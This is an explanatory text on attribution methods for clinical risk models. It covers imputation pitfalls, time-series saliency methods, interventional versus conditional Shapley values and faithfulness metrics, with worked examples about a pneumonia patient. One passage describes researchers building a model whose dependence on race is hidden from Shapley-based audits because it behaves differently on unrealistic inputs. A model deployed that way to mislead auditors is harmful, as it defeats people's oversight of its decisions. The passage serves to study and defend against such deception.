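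Developers can impute a missing result, which means filling the gap with a substitute such as the patient's last result, the training median or an estimate from other columns. They can also add a missingness indicator, an extra column that records whether a result exists. XGBoost accepts missing values directly and learns which branch to send them down at each split in a tree.

Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the log-odds of death whenever a record contains a lactate result. It also adds 0.3 for each mmol/L above 2.0 and subtracts 0.3 for each mmol/L below. If there is no result, it adds nothing. The attribution to a lactate test depends on whether the baseline is a typical result or no test.

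| Patient's lactate | Compared with a result of 2.0 | Compared with no test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.06 | +0.74 |
| 4.2 | +0.66 | +1.46 |

A normal result of 1.8 slightly lowers the risk under one comparison and raises it considerably under the other. For the woman with pneumonia, a display that shows only "lactate: +1.46" doesn't reveal that 0.8 comes from the order. Listing the order and the value separately would solve this.

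Imputed values need even more care. Suppose that nobody measured a patient's lactate and the software filled in the training median of 1.8. In a logistic regression with a weight of 0.3 and a baseline of 2.4, lactate gets an attribution of −0.18. The doctor sees a reassuring lactate that lowers the predicted risk, but the patient never had the test.

A model can also use an imputed value to detect that a test is missing. If the software fills gaps with the training mean of 2.43 and the laboratory reports one decimal place, a tree can identify the untested patients by checking whether lactate lies between 2.42 and 2.44. The attribution shown for lactate then belongs to the missing test. If the software instead estimates lactate from blood pressure and heart rate, some or all of the attribution belongs to those two measurements. An analyst can correct for this by treating the imputation and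 the model as a single system and computing attributions for the entries that staff actually made. The display should at least mark the value as imputed.

When a test result is carried forward, a method that scores each cell may divide the test's importance among several hours. In the woman's grid, one creatinine test fills six hourly cells, five of which contain no new information, and each cell's score may look negligible. Adding the six scores better reflects the test's importance.

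### Image heatmaps on time series

A grid of hours and variables is laid out like an image, so heatmap methods can be applied to it unchanged. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 artificial datasets in which each sample had 50 variables and 50 time steps. In most of them, they planted a signal by adding a constant to certain cells in one class and subtracting it in the other. These cells could be, for example, a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moved from sample to sample, or a few variables over most of the time steps.

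The researchers trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read the steps in order, one kind that slid filters along the time axis, and a transformer. They applied ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a sampling version of Shapley values, and added a random ranking for comparison. The published results cover only networks that classified more than 95% of samples correctly. To test each ranking, they replaced the top-ranked cells with new values from the process that had generated the background, so the altered samples still resembled the training data. This is rarely possible with real patient data because nobody knows the process that generates it.

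Most combinations of network and method failed. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable in those steps, whether or not it carried signal. In the woman's case, such a heatmap might correctly mark the second hour, when her blood pressure fell, but also highlight her heart rate, creatinine and lactate in that hour. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. With the LSTM, a common recurrent network, the methods did not consistently beat the random ranking.

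The same methods worked fairly well when an image network treated the entire grid as a picture and when the researchers rearranged the grid into one long series. Ismail and colleagues infer that the methods fail when a network handles time and variables as separate dimensions, though they could not explain why mathematically. They advise against converting time series to pictures just to make the methods work, since the predictions may get worse.

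Their own remedy is temporal saliency rescaling, which separates the two dimensions:

1. The program computes an ordinary heatmap, sets all variables in one time step to zero and computes the heatmap again. The total change over all cells is the time score of that step.
2. In each step with a time score above a chosen threshold, the program sets one variable at a time to zero and calculates a variable score in the same way.

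The importance of a cell is its time score multiplied by its variable score. Ismail and colleagues tried this with the simplest gradient method on the network with sliding filters. A combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.331 to 0.399 for the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box. This was a real improvement, but the heatmaps were still poor. The method is also slow, since a grid of 48 hours and 135 variables could require 6,529 heatmaps for a single patient.

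Zero was a fair replacement in these datasets because it lay halfway between the signals of the two classes, but it has no such position in a clinical record. The artificial variables were also independent of one another and had no missing values, so the benchmark leaves out two of the main difficulties of health records. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need all the planted cells to classify a sample. If it doesn't, a faithful heatmap would omit some of them and score lower.

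### Replacements that use the patient's history

Later methods try to replace a value with one the patient's record might have contained, rather than with zero. They also need a time window, because a fall in blood pressure in the second hour may not change the predicted risk until the fourth.

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time. It keeps one new measurement and replaces all the others from the same time step. A second network, trained to continue patients' records, generates the replacements from the patient's history and the measurement that stays. The score is:

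I = KL(now ‖ before) − KL(now ‖ partial)

"Now" is the prediction with all the new measurements, "before" is the prediction from the previous time step, and "partial" is the average prediction when only the chosen measurement is real. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the woman's predicted risk rises from 10% to 30% in the second hour. The first term is 0.154. If her new blood pressure alone would have raised the prediction to 25%, the second term is 0.006, and blood pressure scores about 0.147. If her heart rate alone would have raised it to 12%, heart rate scores 0.039. A negative score means the measurement alone would have moved the prediction further from its final value.

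FIT's window is a single time step, so it cannot credit a measurement with a delayed effect. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduces WinIT to solve this. Later readings of a variable contain much of the same information as earlier ones, so WinIT removes them together. To score the blood pressure in hour 2 for the prediction in hour 4, it first removes the pressures from hours 2 to 4, then only those from hours 3 and 4. If the first removal changes the prediction by 15 percentage points and the second by 5, hour 2 gets the difference of 10 points. WinIT averages these differences over a window of later predictions, and its generator fills each gap using only data from before the removed stretch.

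Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar built Dynamask, presented in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), by adapting a method from image research that learns which parts of a picture it can hide. Dynamask gives every cell of the grid a number between 0 and 1. A cell at 1 keeps its value, a cell at 0 gets a replacement, and a cell in between gets a mixture of the two. As Joseph Enguehard explains in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), Dynamask tries to mask as much as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original, and the cells it cannot mask are the important ones. It searches the whole series at once, so a measurement can be important however long it takes to affect the prediction.

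*Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) replaces each masked value with a moving average of the same variable's earlier values. This keeps the numbers realistic, but it means Dynamask detects only changes in a variable, and doctors also care about its level. The woman's creatinine is 2.1 in every cell of her grid, so from the second hour on the replacement is also 2.1. The program can therefore hide those cells without affecting the prediction, and they would look unimportant even if her persistently high creatinine were driving it.

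*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extends a common way of estimating Shapley values to sequences. It replaces removed values with averages from the training data and gives separate attributions to variables, time steps and single cells. To reduce computation, it works backwards from the latest event and merges older events into one block once their joint contribution is small, so the cutoff varies by case. In tests on bank fraud, this could shorten the flagged sequences to 10% of their length. The reduction may be smaller in medicine. If a diabetes diagnosis from six years ago still affects the prediction, TimeSHAP has to keep the events since then separate.

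TimeSHAP originally explained the final prediction of a sequence, but in intensive care a model may update its prediction every day or hour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to explain each of these predictions from the data available at the time.

Leung and colleagues compared several methods on artificial series with known answers. In the first dataset, the label changes as soon as one variable spikes, and in the second it changes some time later. In the third, a hidden state determines which variable matters. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

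| Method | Immediate effect | Delayed effect | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

FIT's score drops sharply when the effect is delayed, as expected from its one-step window. WinIT is almost perfect on the delayed data, but its developers created that dataset to test this ability. DeepLIFT, an older method related to integrated gradients that doesn't treat time specially, scored 0.883 on the same data. None of the methods did well on the hidden-state data, which is probably the closest of the three datasets to a real illness.

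### A comparison on intensive-care records

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compared all of these time-series methods on real patient data. They trained five networks on 48-hour episodes from MIMIC-III (28,626 episodes) and MIMIC-IV (46,140 episodes) to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week. They then removed each method's highest-ranked events and calculated the AOPC.

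They removed events in three ways: deleting the event, replacing its value with the training median for that variable, or replacing its value with the same patient's nearest other result. The table gives the averages for STraTS, a transformer that uses raw measurement values. Higher numbers mean the method found events that influenced the prediction more.

| Method | Event deleted | Median value | Nearest other result |
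|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| Dynamask | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.036 | 0.087 | 0.029 |
| WinIT | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| FIT | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Random ranking | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

Dynamask ranks first by a wide margin in the first column. With median values it drops to fourth place, behind TimeSHAP, which was fifth when the researchers deleted events. The model and the patients are the same in all three columns, so the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the replacement.

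The choice of baseline may also have influenced the table. Yeo and colleagues tried integrated gradients with two baselines: zeros in place of an event's internal representation, which credits the event for having been recorded at all, and the variable's median, which credits the result for being unusual. They kept the median because it scored better on faithfulness. Integrated gradients came first on three of the five networks when the test also used medians, and on none with either of the other replacements. A method may do well partly because it represents an absent value the same way the test does.

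Temporal saliency rescaling brought only small gains on these records. When values were replaced with the nearest result, it beat integrated gradients on all five networks, but never by more than 0.013. When they were replaced with medians, it did better on only one network.

FIT and WinIT scored low, but the table does not test the generated replacements that are central to both methods. Both assume complete series with regular intervals, which hospital records lack. Yeo and colleagues tried training generators on the incomplete data, but removing events gave better results, so they did that instead. Dynamask used the same replacements as the test instead of a moving average. The comparison also comes from a paper whose main purpose is to present a competing method, a temporal sparse autoencoder, which came first on four of the five networks with nearest results.

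WinIT did much better on plausibility. The researchers checked whether each method's top cells matched signs of organ failure according to the SOFA score. On STraTS, WinIT had the highest agreement of any method, with an AUC of 0.621. In the nearest-result test, however, the cells it chose affected the prediction less than half as much as those chosen by temporal saliency rescaling.

Yeo and colleagues consider the nearest other result the most realistic replacement. Like a moving average, however, it can make a persistently dangerous level look less important than a brief spike. If a patient's lactate is 4.2 and the next result is 4.1, replacing the first with the second barely changes the prediction.

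An analyst who suspects that a model relies on test orders can learn more by comparing the other two replacements, deleting the event and substituting the median. Deleting the event removes both the order and the value, while substituting the median removes only what was unusual about the value. In the lactate example, the woman's result contributed 1.46 compared with no test and 0.66 compared with a typical result. The difference of 0.8 is what the model added because someone had ordered the test.

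## Shapley values when clinical measurements are correlated

Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of death only when a patient has both low blood pressure and a noradrenaline infusion. Removing either one lowers the score by 1, so a method that removes one column at a time would credit each with 1, for a total of 2, although together they add only 1. Shapley values avoid this double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In a prediction model, the columns are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

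### The formula

The calculation starts with no known columns and reveals the patient's values one at a time. Each column receives the change in the expected prediction at the moment its value appears. The order matters. In the example above, whichever of the two columns comes second gets the full 1 and the first gets nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each column 0.5. In general, the Shapley value of column i is:

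φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of columns, and the sum runs over every set S of columns that leaves out column i. The value function v(S) is the expected prediction when only the columns in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in S come before i. The row for the woman with pneumonia has eight columns, which gives 40,320 orders but only 256 sets.

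*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists the four properties that lead to this formula. The attributions add up to the difference between v when all columns are known and v when none are. Two columns that contribute equally to every set get equal attributions, and a column that never changes v gets zero. If a game is the sum of two others, each column's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two games. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties.

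The proof takes v as given, however, so it doesn't help anyone decide what a model would predict from creatinine alone.

### SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined v(S) as the average prediction for patients who share the known values. They called the resulting attributions SHAP values. A patient's SHAP values sum to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction over all patients.

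Few hospitals have enough patients with the same age, creatinine and lactate to calculate such an average directly. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggested treating the columns as independent, so that a program can fill in the absent columns with values from any patients. Under this assumption, a column's attribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the column's mean.

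KernelSHAP works on any model:

1. The program chooses sets of columns to keep.
2. For each set, it copies the patient's values in those columns into the rows of some background patients, runs the model and averages the predictions.
3. It fits a linear regression that predicts these averages from which columns it kept. The coefficients are the attributions.

LIME weights its altered copies by a rule of thumb, but Lundberg and Lee proved that the KernelSHAP regression recovers Shapley values if each set has the weight

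w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With eight columns, a set of one or seven columns has a weight of 0.125 and a set of four has 0.00625. The very small and very large sets count most because they come closest to showing what a column does alone and what its removal does to an otherwise complete row.

Eight columns have 254 subsets, not counting the empty and full sets, so KernelSHAP with 100 background patients needs 25,400 predictions to explain one patient. Thirty columns have more than a billion subsets, so the program samples some of them and the result is approximate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast for every model.

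TreeSHAP is fast because it works only on decision trees, which lets it pass through each tree once and track all the feature subsets together. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For an XGBoost model with 500 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million steps per patient, however many columns the table has.

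The original version of TreeSHAP follows both branches when a tree splits on an absent column, and weights them by how many training patients went each way. A later version fills in absent columns with values from background patients, and its running time grows with the number of those patients. The two versions can give different attributions for the same patient and model, so a clinical paper that reports "TreeSHAP values" without naming the version leaves out information the reader needs.

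### Creatinine and urea

Urea and creatinine both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they usually rise together. Suppose the two measurements are standardized and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8. A model computes its score as 2·x₁, where x₁ is creatinine, and ignores urea, x₂. A patient with a value of 1.5 for both measurements has a score of 3, and the average score is zero.

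An interventional Shapley value, which some papers call marginal, fills in an absent column with values from all patients, regardless of the current patient's known columns. A conditional Shapley value, which some papers call observational, uses only values that are likely given those columns. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent, which clinical measurements rarely are.

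| Known columns | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 3 | 3 |
| Urea | 0 | 2.4 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Only the third row differs. If urea is 1.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the expected creatinine is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the model doubles this to give a score of 2.4. The interventional version doesn't use the correlation, so its expected creatinine is the average and its expected score is 0.

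In the interventional version, creatinine adds 3 in either order and urea adds nothing, so their attributions are 3 and 0. In the conditional version, creatinine adds 3 if it comes first but only 0.6 if it comes after urea, for an average of 1.8. Urea adds 2.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 1.2, which is 40% of the total attribution even though the model does not use urea.

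Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for any linear model with two such columns, weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The first term is the interventional value. The second moves credit from one column to the other, here 1.2 from creatinine to urea.

A second model shows the weakness of the interventional version. Its score is x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), which changes sharply when creatinine and urea diverge. For this patient the two are equal, so the second term is zero and the score is 1.5, but the interventional attributions are 16.5 for creatinine and −15 for urea.

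These numbers are faithful in one sense, because raising urea alone would lower this model's score. But a doctor could easily conclude that high urea is protecting the patient from an enormous risk, when her score is only slightly raised. The program calculated the scores this patient would get if she kept her creatinine of 1.5 but had somebody else's urea. Half of these artificial patients have below-average urea, compared with only about 2% of real patients with that creatinine. The attributions therefore depend heavily on how the model scores kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

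The conditional attributions are 3.9 and −2.4. They are smaller because the program fills in likelier values, but urea still appears protective.

### The case for interventional values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a patient's real creatinine from the number in the model's creatinine column. Kidney disease raises both creatinine and urea in the patient, but the model takes them as separate inputs, and changing one leaves the other as it was. An attribution should describe how the inputs produce the output, so it should measure what happens when someone sets one input to a given value. In the mathematics of causation, this is the interventional average, which can be computed without knowing what causes what in the patient.

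Their example is a function that takes two yes-or-no inputs, which always agree, and uses only the first. When both are "yes", the output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5, and conditional Shapley values give each input 0.25. This is consistent with the rule that an unused input gets zero, because the rule applies to inputs that don't change v. Once v includes the correlation, the second input does change v, even though it never changes the model's output.

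Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong definition for SHAP but still calculated the right quantity, because they assumed independence to save computing time. They warn against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates and note that the developers of TreeSHAP have since changed the program accordingly.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed when features are correlated. He shows that it averages the attributions from two contradictory causal assumptions. In the first example, the attributions would be 3 and 0 if creatinine determined urea, and 0.6 and 2.4 if urea determined creatinine. Averaging them gives the conditional values, 1.8 and 1.2. Neither assumption is true, since the kidneys affect both measurements.

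That is a good reason not to read 1.2 as the effect of urea on anything, but the number still has meaning. Someone who knew only the patient's urea should expect a score of 2.4 instead of 0, so urea is informative, and the conditional version correctly reflects this.

### The case for conditional values

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland took the opposite view in 2019. They kept Lundberg and Lee's definition but tried to calculate it more accurately by no longer assuming that columns are independent. They estimated the absent values in several ways. One method assumes that all columns follow a joint normal distribution. Another, a Gaussian copula, preserves the shape of each column's distribution, such as the long upper tail of creatinine. A third draws values from training rows that resemble the patient.

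The main argument for this approach is that interventional values require predictions for unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld, who opposes the conditional version, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. Computing interventional values on hospital data can create many such combinations, including a pregnant man or a patient with high creatinine and normal kidney filtration. The model has no training patients like these to learn from. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which is easier to fix than a conceptual error. He may be right, but an analyst looking at attributions of 16.5 and −15 still has the problem.

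Conditional values have a practical weakness of their own, because an analyst can change them just by adding columns that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a national health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI received no credit under interventional values, but it did under conditional values, which also lowered the relative importance of the other columns. When the researchers left BMI out of the explanation as well, the attributions changed again.

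Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional Shapley values could help detect proxies for an excluded variable. If a hospital excludes ethnicity from a model that still reconstructs it from postcode and language, conditional values would give ethnicity some credit. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such a proxy.

For an audit, however, spreading credit across correlated measurements can hide a fault. If a model relies on whether doctors ordered a lactate test, conditional Shapley values would give part of the credit to low blood pressure and noradrenaline, because both make a test more likely. The model would then appear to depend less on test orders, and more on the patient's condition, than it does.

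### Choosing by the question

Chen and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are right in general. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and they support the argument with two experiments.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the American lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced the top features with their average values, one at a time, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

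This result was almost guaranteed, because the experiment measured how much the log-odds change when a feature moves to its mean, and in a linear model that change is exactly the feature's interventional value. The result confirms that interventional values describe the model, but it is weak evidence about what would help an applicant, who may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

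The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values did. If the lasso drops one of the 40 in favour of a correlated neighbour, the dropped gene's interventional value is zero, but its conditional value includes some of the credit for the neighbour's effect on the prediction.

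Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, also worked. The elastic net's interventional values recovered more true genes than the lasso's did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The elastic net is probably the better option for a researcher looking for biomarkers.

In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) argue that users shouldn't have to choose. They divide each conditional value into a direct part, which comes from the model's use of the column, and a dependence part, which comes from what the column reveals about other columns. In the first creatinine example, creatinine's 1.8 is all direct and urea's 1.2 is all dependence, so a doctor could see that the model doesn't use urea. However, the direct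 parts no longer add up to the score of 3, and creatinine's 1.8 still understates its role in the calculation.

Michiels and colleagues' medical example is less convincing. A model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate alone, and obese patients tend to have higher heart rates. They argue that the explanation should credit obesity, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk. But a correlation between the two columns cannot establish that weight loss lowers the heart rate. They acknowledge that causal relations would be preferable, but use correlations because causal knowledge is often unavailable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses causal relations by considering interventions on the other features, but the resulting quantities are harder to estimate from data, and its general algorithm needs a causal model as input.

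### Grouping and restricting

An analyst can also treat a group of correlated columns as a single player, much as LIME treats a patch of pixels as one feature. In a clinical table, the analyst has to define the groups using clinical knowledge or the correlations.

If creatinine and urea are treated as one "kidney" player, they enter and leave each coalition together. The group's value is 3 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. Interventional and conditional values now agree, because no feature outside the group is correlated with those inside it. In a real table they would still differ somewhat, since creatinine is also related to age and sex. The group's value doesn't show which of its columns the model uses, so an auditor who suspects a particular column has to compute values for the columns separately.

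Grouping also saves time, because thirty columns in six groups leave 64 sets to evaluate instead of about a billion. Partition SHAP, part of the standard SHAP software, arranges features in a hierarchy of groups. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the method's developers claim that it needs about M² model evaluations for M features instead of 2^M. For 30 columns, that would be about 900 instead of a billion.

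A different response is to keep interventional values but discard the most unrealistic inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their version ManifoldShap. The analyst first defines a region Z that contains realistic patients, for instance by training a classifier to tell real rows from scrambled ones. The value function then averages only over artificial patients inside the region:

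v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

The "do" means the program sets the known columns to the patient's values without adjusting the others. In the table below, Z contains the most typical 95% of patients.

| Version | First model: creatinine, urea | Second model: creatinine, urea |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3.0, 0 | 16.5, −15.0 |
| Restricted to typical patients | 2.2, 0.8 | 8.2, −6.7 |
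| Conditional | 1.8, 1.2 | 3.9, −2.4 |
| One kidney group | 3.0 together | 1.5 together |

The restricted values lie between the other two. They reduce the extreme numbers in the second model but give urea some credit in the first. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy, which an analyst can adjust by resizing the region.

The test used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that depends only on the first. The function was then altered to depend on the second feature as well, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. No test on ordinary data could distinguish the two functions. The table shows how often each version ranked the second feature first among 500 cases.

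| Version | Original function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional values put the unused feature first in more than 30% of cases even with the original function.

The same weakness allows a developer to deceive an auditor. Taufiq and colleagues built a model for 6,172 criminal defendants that relied entirely on race for realistic inputs and on two invented columns, both correlated with race, for unrealistic ones. Interventional and conditional Shapley values both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. The test slightly favours ManifoldShap because the same kind of classifier defined the realistic region for both the altered model and the explanation. An auditor would have to estimate that region without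 the developer's help, which is difficult for rare combinations of diseases. If the estimated region is too small, it excludes real patients with unusual but important results.

### Conditional values with TabPFN

Estimating each conditional value can be treated as a prediction problem. To estimate v for the set "age and lactate", an analyst can fit a regression that predicts the original model's output from age and lactate alone. Fitting a separate regression for every set is usually the most accurate, but it takes 254 regressions for eight columns and 16,382 for 14.

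TabPFN can make predictions from a table without training, so Olsen and Christensen used it for these regressions. For each set, they gave it the training rows with only that set's columns, and the original model's predictions as labels. The method can explain any model, including a hospital's existing one.

They first tested it on artificial data with eight normally distributed columns, for which they could calculate the true conditional values. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assume a normal distribution were even more accurate, as expected on normal data, but became notably less accurate when they switched to another distribution. Using one TabPFN prediction per case instead of averaging eight cut the total time for 250 cases from 210 to 64 seconds, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

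Olsen and Christensen tried a shortcut in which they supplied the complete table to TabPFN once and marked the absent columns as missing in the test rows, rather than running TabPFN separately for each set of columns. This produced large errors. TabPFN accepts missing values, but the researchers suspect that its artificial training tables contained too few examples of entirely empty columns.

The true values are unknown for real data, so the error measures how far the estimate from each set of columns is from the model's full prediction. Lower is better, but the error cannot reach zero because a few columns cannot determine the whole prediction. The table shows three of the five datasets and each method's total run time.

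| Dataset | Model explained | Assuming independence | Best method without TabPFN | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 columns | Smooth regression | 9.144 (4 min) | 1.180 (11 h 48 min) | 1.142 (4 min) |
| Diabetes, 10 columns | Linear regression | 0.196 (38 s) | 0.126 (2 s) | 0.125 (12 min) |
| Wine, 11 columns | Random forest | 0.145 (4 h) | 0.071 (9 h 21 min) | 0.129 (29 min) |

TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary ones, so the times are only roughly comparable.

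The abalone result is less impressive than it looks, because another regression method reached 1.185 in under four minutes. On the diabetes data, plain linear regression was practically as accurate as TabPFN and took two seconds. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it is not the most accurate method. That is hard to reconcile with the wine data, where its error was 80% higher than the best method's and not far below the error from assuming independence. The model being explained there was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and TabPFN approximates smooth functions better. Gradient-boosted trees also predict in steps, and they are the models a hospital is most likely to want explained. The researchers advise estimating conditional values with a method similar to the model being explained, which for XGBoost means a tree-based method.

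The largest dataset, on adult incomes, had 14 columns. TabPFN came close to the best tree-based method, with an error of 0.029 against 0.026. Olsen and Christensen report that it ran in three days instead of 35, explaining predictions for 162 people in that time. A hospital table with 50 columns would require sampling or grouping, regardless of which method estimates the averages.

### Attributions built into the model

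Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid the separate calculation. Their network, ShapPFN, is designed much like TabPFN but outputs a base value and one contribution per column, which add up to the score by construction.

That alone doesn't make them Shapley values, since a network could divide a score among its columns in many ways. The researchers therefore hid random sets of columns during training and filled them in from randomly chosen rows, as in the interventional version. They penalised the network whenever the contributions of the remaining columns didn't add up to the average prediction. The penalty uses KernelSHAP's weights.

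ShapPFN was trained on 256,000 artificial tables with two to five columns each. Its average AUC on standard benchmark datasets was 0.848, the same as a similar network without the penalty. TabPFN version 2 scored 0.872 and a random forest 0.851, so ShapPFN gives fast explanations but predicts somewhat less well than the best available model.

Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN's attributions with KernelSHAP's on 14 datasets with few columns, explaining 50 cases in each. The average R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.963, compared with 0.179 without the penalty. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average and KernelSHAP took 610 seconds, but a few slow datasets inflate the KernelSHAP average, and the typical speedup was about 1,400-fold. Agreement was lowest, at 0.919, on a dataset of Indian liver patients, where KernelSHAP took 19 minutes and ShapPFN took 0.04 seconds.

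At that speed, a doctor could change a value at the bedside and see new attributions immediately. But ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a hospital that wants these attributions has to replace its existing model. Its attributions are also interventional, so if it learned something like the second creatinine model, it would return attributions of 16.5 and −15.

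## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ widely for the same prediction. Both calculations are correct, so an analyst can't find out which version describes the model better by repeating the arithmetic. To test faithfulness, the analyst changes the patient's record, runs the model again and checks whether the change in its output fits the attribution. The analyst needs access to the model and has to decide how to change the record.

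### Removing and restoring features

A deletion curve shows the model's score as the analyst removes features one by one, highest-ranked first. An insertion curve shows the score as the analyst starts from a baseline record and restores the patient's values in the same order. If the ranking is accurate, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly.

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for the woman with pneumonia, and a 10% risk when all her values are set to the baseline. An attribution ranks lactate first, noradrenaline second and arterial pressure third. In the table below, the middle column shows the deletion curve and the last column shows the insertion curve.

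| Top-ranked features | Risk without them | Risk with only them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Lactate | 31% | 17% |
| Lactate, noradrenaline | 20% | 30% |
| Lactate, noradrenaline, arterial pressure | 15% | 36% |

Two common criteria, first used on text, can each be applied to a single row of such a table. Let s(x) be the model's score for record x, and let R be the set of features listed in an explanation. x∖R is the record without those features, and x_R is the record with only them.

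comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x_R)

If the explanation names lactate and noradrenaline, its comprehensiveness is 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points and its sufficiency is 40 − 30 = 10 points. High comprehensiveness is good. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means the named features alone nearly reproduce the original score.

The AOPC averages the drop over several rows. If Rₖ contains the k highest-ranked features, then:

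AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [ s(x) − s(x∖Rₖ) ], for k from 1 to K

For the three features above, this is (9 + 20 + 25)/3 = 18 points.

Values that lower the predicted risk, such as a normal creatinine, complicate these calculations because removing them raises the score. If an attribution ranks features by absolute contribution, a correct ranking may alternate between values that raise the score and values that lower it, and the effects of removing them will partly cancel. The analyst can avoid this by ranking only the features that raise the score, or by averaging the absolute changes.

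Infidelity tests the attribution's numbers as well as its ranking:

infidelity(φ) = E[ ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

Here I lists the amount the analyst subtracts from each column, and φᵢ is the attribution per unit of column i. The sum is the drop the attribution predicts, the square brackets contain the actual drop, and E is the average of the squared error over many random changes.

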